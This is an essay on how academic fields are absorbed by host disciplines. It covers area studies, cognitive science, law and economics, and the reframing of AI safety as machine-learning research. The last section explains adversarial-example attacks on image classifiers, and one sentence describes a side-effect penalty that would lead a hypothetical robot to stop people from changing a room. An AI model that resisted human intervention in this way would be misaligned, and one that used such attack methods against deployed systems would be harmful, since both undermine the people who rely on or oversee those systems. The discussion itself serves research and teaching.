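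The theorists whom Johnson and Keehn feared therefore did not win, but the departments kept the power that Bates described. The 2025 preprint indirectly supports this reading because it still calls for changes. According to Pepinsky's summary in *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, it asks departments to reward service to area studies and to political science equally, twenty-eight years after Bates asked them to change their rewards. It also calls for local scholars to be full research partners with full credit, rather than assistants or data collectors.

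However, area specialists' claim to define their own subject has always been contested. Critics have long objected that the regions are arbitrary and reflect the interests of empires. Ahram discusses this objection in *The theory and method of comparative area studies* and notes that even Latin America, a fairly coherent region compared with Southeast Asia, stretches from the tropics to the Antarctic and contains many languages and religions. It is therefore fair for a department to ask a specialist why Southeast Asia is a useful category, even though the department also controls her salary.

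### The centres' funding in 2026

The centres are now in more immediate danger. President Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed no money for Title VI or Fulbright-Hays, a related programme for research and training overseas. Congress funded both anyway, according to *Two NC members of Congress push federal support for foreign language education* (Carolina Public Press, 2026).

The administration has continued to press for cuts by other means. In July 2026 the Department of Education proposed to rescind the regulations for both programmes, saying it wanted to align them with priorities such as workforce readiness and national competitiveness. The White House also asked Congress to cancel $810 million it had already approved for 2026, including about $70 million for Title VI. JNCL, a group that lobbies for language teaching, warned in its appeal *White House Office of Management and Budget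 (OMB) to rescind $810 million* that applicants might receive no awards. It also reported that many members of Congress and the Government Accountability Office believed the move violated the Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved.

Two members of Congress from North Carolina, Deborah Ross and Valerie Foushee, have proposed a bill to renew Title VI, which Congress last reauthorised in 2008. Universities are also reducing their commitment to languages. Carolina Public Press reports that only 11% of American colleges and universities require students to reach an intermediate level in a foreign language.

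If the federal money stops, political science departments will still have their professors and their power to hire, but they will need another way to teach Indonesian or to bring political scientists together with the historians and anthropologists who work on the same country. *Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies* warns political scientists that their own subfield depends on the institutions that now do this work, which the departments never had to pay for in full.

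## How psychology came to dominate cognitive science

Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by several disciplines, acquired a society, a journal and a few departments, whereas area studies had centres but few permanent posts of its own. Cognitive science still has these institutions, but over the following decades psychologists came to write most of its papers.

Cognitive science began with the idea that thinking is a form of computation. Young children, for example, often say "goed" instead of "went". A linguist can describe the rule the children are overusing, and a psychologist can test when they overuse it. A computer scientist can write a program that learns verbs and see whether it makes the same mistake. None of them is likely to fully explain the mistake alone.

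### The six disciplines in Sloan's report

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began to support cognitive science in the 1970s. In 1978 the psychologist George Miller and two co-authors wrote a report on the state of the field for the foundation's advisers. They gave the field a common aim, "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*). Their hexagonal diagram linked psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology, with different lines for strong and weak links.

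Psychologists didn't dominate cognitive science at first. Two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, and two psychologists with a strong interest in AI, Allan Collins and Don Norman, founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. Schank, Collins and Norman set up the Cognitive Science Society two years later. According to Gentner, the psychologists who joined felt their discipline had a lot to learn from AI. Linguists also belonged to the core group, while philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists played smaller roles from the start.

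### How one discipline can fill a shared journal

One discipline can come to dominate a joint journal without anyone planning it, simply because it has more members. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, notes that the American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000. If one in a hundred psychologists and five in a hundred anthropologists each sent the journal a paper, the editors would receive 1,180 papers from psychologists and 500 from anthropologists. If they accepted both at the same rate, psychologists would write 70% of the articles from the two groups, even though anthropologists were five times as likely to submit.

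Psychologists will then probably review more of the papers. Gentner asks reviewers to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on people, so presumably many do. Faced with such a reviewer, an AI researcher with a good simulation must learn to run experiments or publish elsewhere. Gentner adds that people recognise excellent work more easily in their own discipline.

Researchers in the other disciplines had their own reasons to stay away. Many in AI took jobs in industry that didn't require them to think about human cognition. Anthropologists often prefer to publish books, and Bender says most of them find the society's annual conference too expensive and badly timed.

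In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) add that cognitive scientists and cognitive psychologists now have almost the same goal. The society says its members share the goal of understanding the human mind, and doesn't mention computers or animals. Students also can't master six disciplines in one doctorate, so most programmes make them expert in one and give them a working knowledge of others. None of this gives psychologists a reason to rename the journal or close the society, since both suit them well.

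### Four ways to measure the takeover

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Núñez, Allen and colleagues asked whether the founding disciplines had combined into one science. They distinguished a multidisciplinary field, in which several disciplines study the same subject, from an interdisciplinary one, in which researchers also integrate their theories and methods. They used four indicators, two based on publications and two on institutions.

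- Authors' departments. They recorded the affiliations of the authors of all 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000. Psychology departments dominated and anthropologists were virtually absent. Fewer than 10% of affiliations were with departments or programmes in cognitive science itself.
- Citations between journals. For 2000, 2007 and 2014, they examined which journals *Cognitive Science* cited and which cited it, then grouped journals with similar patterns. It fell among the psychology journals.
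- Professors' training. They looked up the subjects in which the faculty of cognitive science doctoral programmes had trained. Psychologists were prominent overall, but the mix varied. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leaned towards psychology, Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and the Central European University towards neuroscience. None of the programmes had a professor who had trained in anthropology.
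- Courses. They compared what cognitive science students had to study and found strikingly little agreement. No programme required a course in anthropology.

They concluded that the field had failed to become "a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field" and that, judged by its publications, psychology had largely subsumed it. The variety of courses supports the first conclusion, because it shows that cognitive scientists lack a common core, but not the second, because students who each learn something different aren't all learning psychology. The evidence for the second comes mainly from the publications, with some support from the professors' training.

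Gentner looked at the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008, and found that psychologists' share of authors rose from about a quarter to over half, though eight issues is a small sample. *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019) used better data, the disciplines that authors listed when they submitted papers. According to Gentner's summary of Cooper's figures, psychology fell from 78.0% of submissions in the years after 2002 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, so its share may have stopped growing. Over the same period, linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%, but AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%.

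The earlier percentages add up to more than 100 because authors could list several disciplines. The average submission listed 1.25 of these three fields in the earlier period and 1.08 in the later one. Papers that combine disciplines have therefore probably become rarer, unless authors switched to other combinations, such as psychology with neuroscience.

### Objections to the evidence

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published a set of replies to Núñez and colleagues later in 2019. Some of them questioned the measurements.

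Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticised how Núñez and colleagues had grouped the journals. Their method, hierarchical clustering, joins the most similar journals first, then the most similar groups, until every journal is on a single tree. Each journal can be on only one branch, so if 60% of a journal's citations link it to psychology and 40% to linguistics, it will probably end up on the psychology branch, and the tree will hardly show the linguistics. A map that allows links in several directions would suit a field that is supposed to connect disciplines.

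Schunn also noticed that between 2000 and 2014 *Cognitive Science* and two similar journals formed a tighter group and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. If psychology were simply absorbing the field, we would expect that distance to shrink. This weakens the citation indicator considerably, though Schunn agrees that psychologists are the most prominent group in the field.

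Bender objected that both publication measures relied on one journal. She examined *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's other journal, which publishes groups of papers on chosen subjects. Of 442 such papers from 2009 to 2018, 55 (12%) concerned anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But the editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, and one of the journal's 42 subjects was the role of anthropology in cognitive science. Her count shows that editors can bring a missing discipline back when they try, but it isn't good evidence that anthropologists had been present in the field all along. Bender accepts that the overall imbalance is real.

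Bender gives a more damaging example against the citation indicator, an article in *Cognitive Science* by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris on how people in rural Madagascar understand death. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals. A count of citations between journals would therefore miss nearly all the anthropology the article cites. She adds that affiliations are misleading too, because anthropologists who study cognition often work in other departments.

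A later study, Abburu and Mukherjee's *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (2024), largely answers the complaint about relying on one journal, at least for authorship. In publications from 2012 to 2022, psychology departments supplied 57% of the first authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, and 50% in the society's conference proceedings. These figures may be slightly low, because the study did not count departments with names such as "psychological and brain sciences" as psychology.

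Psychology departments supplied 57% of the first authors in the cognitive science journals, nearly matching their 59% share in *Psychological Science*, one of psychology's own leading journals.

Abburu and Mukherjee also compared article keywords. Eight of the ten most common keywords in the two cognitive science journals were also among the ten most common in two psychology journals. The exceptions were computational modelling and language acquisition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ten most common keywords made up only about 6.5% of all keywords in the cognitive science journals. Their data end in 2022, too early to show whether the recent success of language models has drawn computer scientists back to the field.

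### Was it ever meant to be one science?

Other replies accepted most of the numbers but rejected the standard. Gentner argues that cognitive science was never supposed to have a single theory. She compares the field to a group of people who speak six languages between them, trying to solve a common problem. They don't need to invent a seventh, as long as each person learns one or two of the others.

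Gentner asked two of the founders what they had intended. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said that he and his colleagues had simply wanted a journal for theoretical exchange between AI, psychology and computational linguistics. Both were recalling events from forty years earlier, and Gentner had sent them the critical article with her question. The 1978 report doesn't settle what the founders intended, since people can share a research objective without sharing a theory. *A Cognitive Reformation*, another reply to the critical article, maintains that the field did aim to become interdisciplinary over time.

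Gentner's best evidence for openness is the arrival of connectionism in the 1980s. The founders had mostly assumed that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. Connectionists modelled it with networks of artificial neurons and claimed that such a network could learn the past tenses of English verbs. The arguments were fierce, but the journal published the newcomers' papers. Gentner says the field would have missed this work if it had already settled on one theory.

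Núñez and colleagues had also used a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists in a successful research programme share a "hard core" of assumptions that they don't question. Cooper thinks this is the wrong way to judge an entire discipline. Schunn points out that cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether people forget because memories decay or because memories interfere with one another. Psychology might therefore fail the test too.

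Schunn also sees an advantage in the variety of courses and professors. Small departments compete for students, so it makes sense for one to specialise in linguistics and another in neuroscience. If they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in its funding would hurt every department.

*Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'* (McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) goes further and calls the field thriving in both research and education. Rosenbloom and Forbus think students are beginning to speak the field's mix of technical terms like a native language, although they base this on their own observation of students and young researchers. *Becoming cognitive science* (Goldstone, 2019) also describes the field as an intellectual success, but refers to its "looming absorption" into psychology.

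Even if all these arguments are right, psychologists could still write most of the papers. Gentner accepts that they do and calls their dominance a threat. Her standard is in one respect harder to meet than the one she rejects, because a conversation between disciplines requires the other disciplines to stay. A field with a single agreed theory could continue even if most of its members were psychologists, provided they had all learned the theory.

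In *Psychology Is – and Should Be – Central to Cognitive Science*, Coltheart (2023) disagrees that the imbalance is a problem. He argues that psychology has a special status that the other five disciplines lack. This is plausible if the goal is to understand the human mind, but less so if the goal also includes understanding intelligence in animals and machines, as Rosenbloom and Forbus think it should.

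### What each indicator can detect

A count of psychologists also can't show which field changed. Before the 1960s, behaviourists dominated American psychology and thought scientists should study behaviour rather than mental processes. Psychologists now routinely build computational models of the mind, and Gentner gives cognitive science much of the credit. According to Abburu and Mukherjee, Cooper suggests that cognitive psychology is turning into cognitive science. Psychologists may have come to dominate the journal partly because they had already adopted its ideas.

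Each of the four indicators is best at detecting one kind of absorption.

| Indicator | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' departments | Researchers from the host filling the field's journals | Ideas that spread without their authors, and people who work outside their original discipline |
| Citations between journals | The field's literature merging with the host's | Books, and ideas that people no longer credit |
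| Professors' training | People from the host taking the field's posts | Professors who changed their methods after their doctorates |
| Required courses | The host's curriculum replacing the field's own | Students who learn the field's ideas in the host's departments |

The indicators can even point the wrong way. If psychologists adopted every useful idea in cognitive science and then published only in psychology journals, their share of the authors in *Cognitive Science* would fall, and the field would appear to be regaining its independence.

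Counting papers by first author also misses joint work between disciplines, because a first author from psychology may have a co-author from computer science. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, estimated that 30–50% of the society's recent work at the time combined disciplines. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* maps co-authorship from 2000 to 2019, an approach that would also work for AI safety.

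None of the four indicators measures whether anyone is still working on the founding problem. One psychologist in a psychology department can pursue the aim in Sloan's report while another fills the same journal with experiments that have little to do with computation. Telling them apart requires examining their papers, for instance by counting how many contain a computational model. Cooper is worried because the use of computational methods in the field seems to be declining.

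## How a foundation placed law and economics inside law schools

The John M. Olin Foundation wanted law schools to take in law and economics, whereas nobody at the Sloan Foundation had planned for psychologists to write most of the papers in cognitive science. John Olin, a manufacturer of chemicals and munitions, set up his foundation in 1953. It had to spend all its money within a generation of his death, so that later trustees couldn't drift away from his conservative purposes, and it made its last grant in 2005. Because the foundation was going to close, it needed other institutions to keep the field going, and law schools could do that for a long time.

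### What economists offered lawyers

Judges and law professors traditionally reason from statutes, earlier decisions and ideas of fairness. Law and economics adds the question of how people will respond to a rule, and at what cost. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, give three standard examples, to which I have added no theory, only invented numbers:

- Contracts. A firm has agreed to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who values it at $120,000, and then somebody else offers $150,000. Under the theory of efficient breach, the firm may break the contract if it pays the first buyer the lost $20,000. It still ends up $30,000 better off, and the first buyer is no worse off.
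- Accidents. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p, a careful person takes it whenever B < pL. A shop that could have spent $200 to remove a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury was negligent, because the expected loss was $500.
- Crime. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the police catch one fraudster in ten, the fine for a $1,000 fraud must exceed $10,000 to deter a purely calculating person.

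An economist can use these calculations to predict behaviour, or to explain why courts adopted a rule, without believing that efficiency should be the law's main goal. Many early members of the movement did believe it, and their work often favoured free markets. The LPE Project's critical essay *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (2018) mentions Louis Kaplow's argument that accident law should not consider the distribution of wealth, and Richard Epstein's view that unions are government-protected monopolies.

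### Why the money went to leading law schools

In 1974 Olin gave $100,000 to a centre at the University of Miami run by Henry Manne, a law professor. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, Olin later endowed centres at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Virginia, Michigan, Columbia, Cornell and Yale, among others, and had spent more than $68 million on the field by the time it closed. The Roundtable is a friendly source, since Olin's long-serving director, James Piereson, once chaired it. The money paid for fellowships for young academics, chairs for established ones, and the American Law and Economics Association.

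The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by Steven Teles, a political scientist who had free access to the Olin Foundation's archives. It describes people learning by trial and error more than carrying out a grand strategy. Olin certainly meant to enter the law schools, but it had to find out which grants worked.

*Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (Farrell, 2009) describes the choice that Teles thinks such a patron faces. It can work through elite institutions, which may change the whole profession but may also spend the money on things the patron dislikes. Or it can build up its own institution, which will keep to the patron's principles but must persuade everyone else to take it seriously.

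Prestige matters a lot in legal scholarship because students edit most law journals. They have many papers to read and little time, and they can see who wrote each one, so Farrell suspects they rely heavily on the reputation of the author's school. An unknown scholar at Harvard therefore has an advantage over an equally good one at a new institute.

The schools also competed with one another. Harvard's professors had been teaching law and economics for years when Olin gave the school $900,000, so there, at least, the foundation enlarged and organised existing work. Steven Shavell, who directed the new programme, told the Harvard Crimson that the grant had prompted the school to bring this work together, and that similar programmes at Yale, Stanford and Chicago had been a factor (*New Program Ties Ec and Law*, 1986).

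### How openly to state the aim

Olin had little control over how elite schools spent its money. According to Teles, its officers accepted this because they thought economics was inherently more "conservative" and "scientific" than most of what law schools taught. They didn't need a dean to share their politics if studying economics would move scholars in the direction they wanted. An openly conservative programme would probably have met much more resistance.

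The foundation did fund openly political work elsewhere. It supported the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, and from 1997 it funded fellowships to help conservatives and libertarians become law professors (discussed in Cady 2016). A funder can have fellows chosen for their views, but it has less control over a centre it endows at Yale, because the centre belongs to the university.

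Olin's grants to Yale law students may have changed little. *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics at Yale*, a blog post by a George Mason law professor who had been an Olin Fellow there, explains that Yale gave financial aid only according to need. If a student was due $10,000, Olin's money replaced Yale's, so the student got nothing extra and Yale had $10,000 to spend on something else. In a 2000 memo, the foundation celebrated the 61 former Yale fellows who had become law professors. Teles thinks some of them would have succeeded anyway, and the former fellow calls that an understatement. But he credits Olin with funding Yale's faculty programme and summer research, and thinks the student money may have helped sceptical professors tolerate the rest.

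### Manne's courses for professors and judges

Manne started a summer school in economics for law professors in 1971, and more than a thousand had attended his programmes by 1999. His two-week course for federal judges began in 1976 and ran once or twice a year until 1998. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken it.

The centre paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and they could bring their families. They called each other by their first names, read economics textbooks, and studied prices, property rights, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. Lecturers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and Paul Samuelson, who was well to his left. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals, thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

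The course was less balanced than its list of lecturers suggested. George Priest, who taught on it regularly, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to safe subjects. Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter about predicting the price of wine. Corporations also helped pay for the course. Manne told Teles that he had written to eleven of them, stressing antitrust (the law against monopolies and price-fixing), and that each had sent $10,000 within weeks.

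Manne admitted judges in the order in which they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges whom his donors wanted to influence. Teles argues that the courses made economics familiar to lawyers and persuaded them that it was a neutral set of tools. The judges helped persuade them, because law professors could hardly dismiss an approach as cranky when respected judges took it seriously.

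### What changed after judges took the course

Judges who attended may have liked markets more to begin with, so a simple comparison with judges who stayed away would be misleading. Ash and colleagues instead compared attenders with other attenders who went in different years. Their study, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2026, uses about 200,000 cases from the federal appeal courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. In simplified form, they estimated

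Y = (judge) + (court and year) + γZ + error,

where Y is a judge's decision in a case, and Z is 0 before the judge attended and 1 afterwards. The judge term removes each judge's usual tendencies. The court-and-year term removes whatever affected all the judges on one court at one time, and because courts mostly assign cases at random, colleagues should face a similar mix. What remains, γ, is the estimated effect of attending.

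For example, imagine two judges on the same court, one who attends in 1980 and one who attends in 1984. Between the late 1970s and 1981–83, the first judge's share of votes against government agencies rises from 40% to 58%, while the second's rises from 45% to 47%. The estimated effect of attending is the first judge's increase of 18 percentage points minus the second's increase of 2, or 16 points.

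This works only if the year a judge attended is unrelated to other changes in the judge's views. The admission rule makes this more plausible, because from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for another session. The party of the president who appointed a judge didn't predict the year of attendance, although the judge's age did.

The researchers measured how close the language of each judicial opinion was to terms typical of law and economics, such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Because judges rarely use these exact terms, they used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers.

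| Outcome | Estimated change after attending | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | The difference fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may already have been shifting |
| Conservative votes in economic appeals | Up 30 points within six years | Only 5% of cases have this coding |
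| Prison sentence after a conviction | Up 6 points | An earlier trend could explain some of it |
| Length of sentence | Up 19.6% | The estimate depends more on the method |
| Antitrust votes | No clear change | The main sample has only about 100 cases |

The result on agencies is the most relevant to the patrons' aims, but it has worrying weaknesses. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges who took the course were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended. Several reasonable adjustments remove this earlier trend, and the effect of the course remains. But the researchers admit that judges who were becoming more conservative may have chosen that moment to apply. The effect itself disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

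The sentencing result is harder to interpret because the curriculum included little criminal law. Imprisonment rose by 8 points for crimes other than drug offences, while the 4-point rise for drug offences was not statistically significant. The study links the difference to Friedman, who always began his lectures by arguing that recreational drugs should be legal. That is possible, but the two effects don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant.

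The comparison judges eventually attended too, so the method can measure only short-run effects. It also cannot show how judges who never applied would have reacted, or separate the effect of the economics from that of two weeks with like-minded colleagues and the centre's later mailings and invitations. A comparison with an equally pleasant course in moral philosophy, for example, would help isolate the effect of the economics.

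Ash and colleagues dropped some of their bolder claims as they revised their paper. In a 2019 draft, they reported that economic language spread to judges who had only sat with an attender, but in the later version they found little evidence that attenders influenced their colleagues. Manne had stressed antitrust to his corporate donors, and an earlier abstract included the claim that the course led to laxer antitrust enforcement, but the final abstract doesn't.

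The researchers also estimate how much the courses contributed to the rise in conservative judging. They multiply an effect of 5 points, far below the 30 in the table, by the 40% of appeal judges who attended. The result, 2 points, is a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative votes between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The 5-point figure is imprecise, so a tenth is a rough guess, but if it's anywhere near right, the effect is large for a two-week course.

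### Why law schools suited this patron

Law professors argued constantly about what effects rules would have but lacked a general method for predicting them, and economics offered one. Many professors also wanted more social science in the curriculum, and the main rival to economics, a movement that applied sociology to law, never became well established in law schools. Professors could keep teaching existing subjects, such as contracts or accidents, and add economic calculations to them.

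Olin's chairs and fellowships then helped adherents of law and economics get posts in law schools. This put them in a stronger position than area specialists, whose centres paid for travel and seminars while others decided on tenure. Once a law faculty has several members who value economic work, they can vote for the next candidate who does it.

Judges gave law and economics an audience outside universities. In operations research, academic rewards had favoured new methods over practical use, and they could have done the same in this field. But when a judge adopts an economic argument, lawyers must read it. In 1993 Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken Manne's course, rejected a federal plan for an alternative water supply after groundwater contamination in Texas, and objected to the environmental agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". Other courts have cited the decision over 200 times.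 He might have ruled the same way without the course, but students now learn the argument as law, regardless of their professors' views on economics.

### Did the field outgrow its patron?

Much of the argument that Olin lost control of the field it had funded comes from Teles himself. As law and economics became respectable, moderate liberals came to dominate it, just as they dominated academic economics. The field also became too mathematical for many law professors to follow. Ash and colleagues add that its scholars now give more attention to evidence and to how people depart from calculated self-interest. A course based on today's research would differ considerably from Manne's.

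The field was never entirely conservative. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) quotes Robert Litan, an economist who had served in the Clinton administration, as calling the field a politically neutral way of thinking. He pointed out that of its two most prominent figures, Guido Calabresi was a liberal and Richard Posner a conservative.

As dean of George Mason University's law school, Manne remade it around law and economics with a strongly libertarian faculty. The school's reputation rose from dismal to respectably second-tier, but Teles concludes that it sacrificed influence for coherence, whereas Olin's elite programmes did the reverse. Farrell suspects that success made George Mason's task harder, because once other schools valued libertarian scholars, they could use their greater funds to hire them first.

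Farrell thinks Teles underestimates what Olin got in return for the dilution. Liberals who would have rejected a libertarian programme accepted an apparently technical one, and came to assume that regulation needs a special justification while markets don't. He uses Litan as an example because Litan was a Democrat who thought his own position was neutral. Farrell admits he can't prove law and economics caused this change. American politics was moving to the right anyway, and economics may simply have given people a convenient language for views they already held.

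Slightly better evidence comes from inside a law school. The 2019 draft by Ash and colleagues describes an experiment by Fisman and others (2009) that used the random assignment of law students to professors. Students taught by a professor with a doctorate in economics behaved less generously in laboratory games one and three years later. Such games are very different from legal judgments, but the result suggests that ordinary teaching can shift values as well as methods, even without a beach setting or a conservative organiser.

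The counter-reading is therefore right about the scholars but probably too strong about the patron. Olin didn't get a generation of free-market law professors from its elite programmes, but it did get a profession in which, as the former Yale fellow observes, a speaker who mentions "exploited workers" can expect to be asked what "exploited" means. Even if many of the people asking vote for the other party, that was a substantial success for a foundation that had hoped to persuade people through economic reasoning.

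## AI safety problems as machine-learning research

Law professors could add economic calculations to courses they already taught. Computer scientists could not at first fit AI safety into their work as easily, because a fear about what a very intelligent machine might do one day left them with nothing to measure yet. Machine learning is the study of programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Papers in the field usually report a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers.

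To turn a fear about future AI into a machine-learning problem, someone has to choose a present-day system to stand in for the future one, collect or build data for it, and pick a score that gets worse when something like the feared event happens. Anyone can then work on the problem, including people who think the original fear is silly. Reviewers can check a score about as easily as reviewers in operations research could check a proof, so academic rewards favour researchers who stay close to the benchmark.

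### From a broken vase to a grid

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues did much of the early work of restating AI safety concerns as machine-learning problems. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they knew what machine-learning reviewers would accept. They illustrated all five of their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem of negative side effects with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else that the robot shouldn't damage.

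One general solution is to penalise change by subtracting from the reward the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the room's present state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw that such a robot would also try to stop people from changing the room. The penalty could instead measure the distance from the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The choice of distance measure also matters, since a spinning fan could count as unchanging or constantly changing.

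Researchers then built small simulated worlds to test such ideas. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, in which a program must get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse. Research groups can run their methods on the same grid and compare the results. A method that fails there will probably fail in an office too, but one that passes may still give a vase no more weight than a paper cup, because the grid contains neither object.

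Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to speculation without much precision. They listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and expected work on their own practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They were framing the subject, in Frickel and Gross's sense, for machine-learning researchers.

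The framing also narrowed the subject to unexpected harm. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an aim but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, so a company that expects the harm and sells the system anyway falls outside the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases to look for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address.

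*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 list. Its four problems were robustness, monitoring (including spotting misuse and unexpected abilities), alignment, and "systemic safety", the use of machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this gave "safety" a broader scope than the 2016 paper had.

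The revision also shows how quickly a stand-in can become outdated. The 2016 paper emphasized reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. By 2021 researchers were also worried about large language models, programs that learn to predict text. One of these, GPT-3, had learned some arithmetic though no one had set out to teach it, so Hendrycks and colleagues added the problem of finding out what a model can do before releasing it.

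Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, had fellowships from the National Science Foundation, which commonly funds American science students, and from Open Philanthropy, the field's main patron. By then, a young researcher could satisfy both funders with the same paper.

### Robustness as a worst case

The robustness problem in the 2016 paper is that a system may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap because it has never seen a pet. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to do well in new conditions and, when it couldn't, to detect that it was doing badly.

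Machine-learning researchers were already studying a neater, related puzzle called adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They had found that they could alter a photograph so slightly that people noticed no difference, yet a good image classifier would mislabel it. This puzzle came from computer vision rather than AI safety, so machine learning was partly absorbing a problem it already studied.

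Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem what became its standard form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of numbers in the network that training adjusts. The loss L is larger when the network's answer is worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The inner part of the formula selects the permitted change that most increases the loss on each image. The outer part selects the θ that gives the lowest average loss under these attacks.

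An invented example shows why tiny changes to an image can have such a large effect. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the image "cat". A photograph of a cat scores 0.5.

The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. She darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the classifier no longer labels the image a cat. If the loss for a cat image with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), a common choice, it rises from 0.47 to 0.97. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01.

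For a classifier this simple, a researcher can work out the worst change exactly and train against it. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) develops this approach. In a deep network, nobody can be sure of finding the worst change. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by calculating which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, taking a small step, and repeating this while staying inside S. They then trained networks on the altered images.

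Under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, their best networks correctly classified over 89% of a standard set of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs. These figures are now only of historical interest, but they also published their code and invited others to break the networks, which made it easy for other groups to work on the problem.

The main gain was that researchers could now prove each other wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, critics either can't test a claim of robustness or can refute it too easily to learn anything. Once the threat model is stated, a single successful attack within it refutes the claim. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated many methods that were claimed to detect adversarial examples.

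But the rules left out most real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and has no reason to keep the changes small because viewers will notice them but won't mind. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern, though they accepted that small changes might still be worth studying for reasons internal to machine learning.

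Research on adversarial attacks also left out the problem of unfamiliar inputs, such as the office pets in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A network can resist every permitted change to its test photographs and still be confidently wrong about a kind of animal that was not in its training data. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined attacks a stepping stone, which is reasonable if the training methods also help with other kinds of unexpected input. Hendrycks and colleagues thought they might, at least partly, but warned researchers against concentrating on any one simplified version of the problem.

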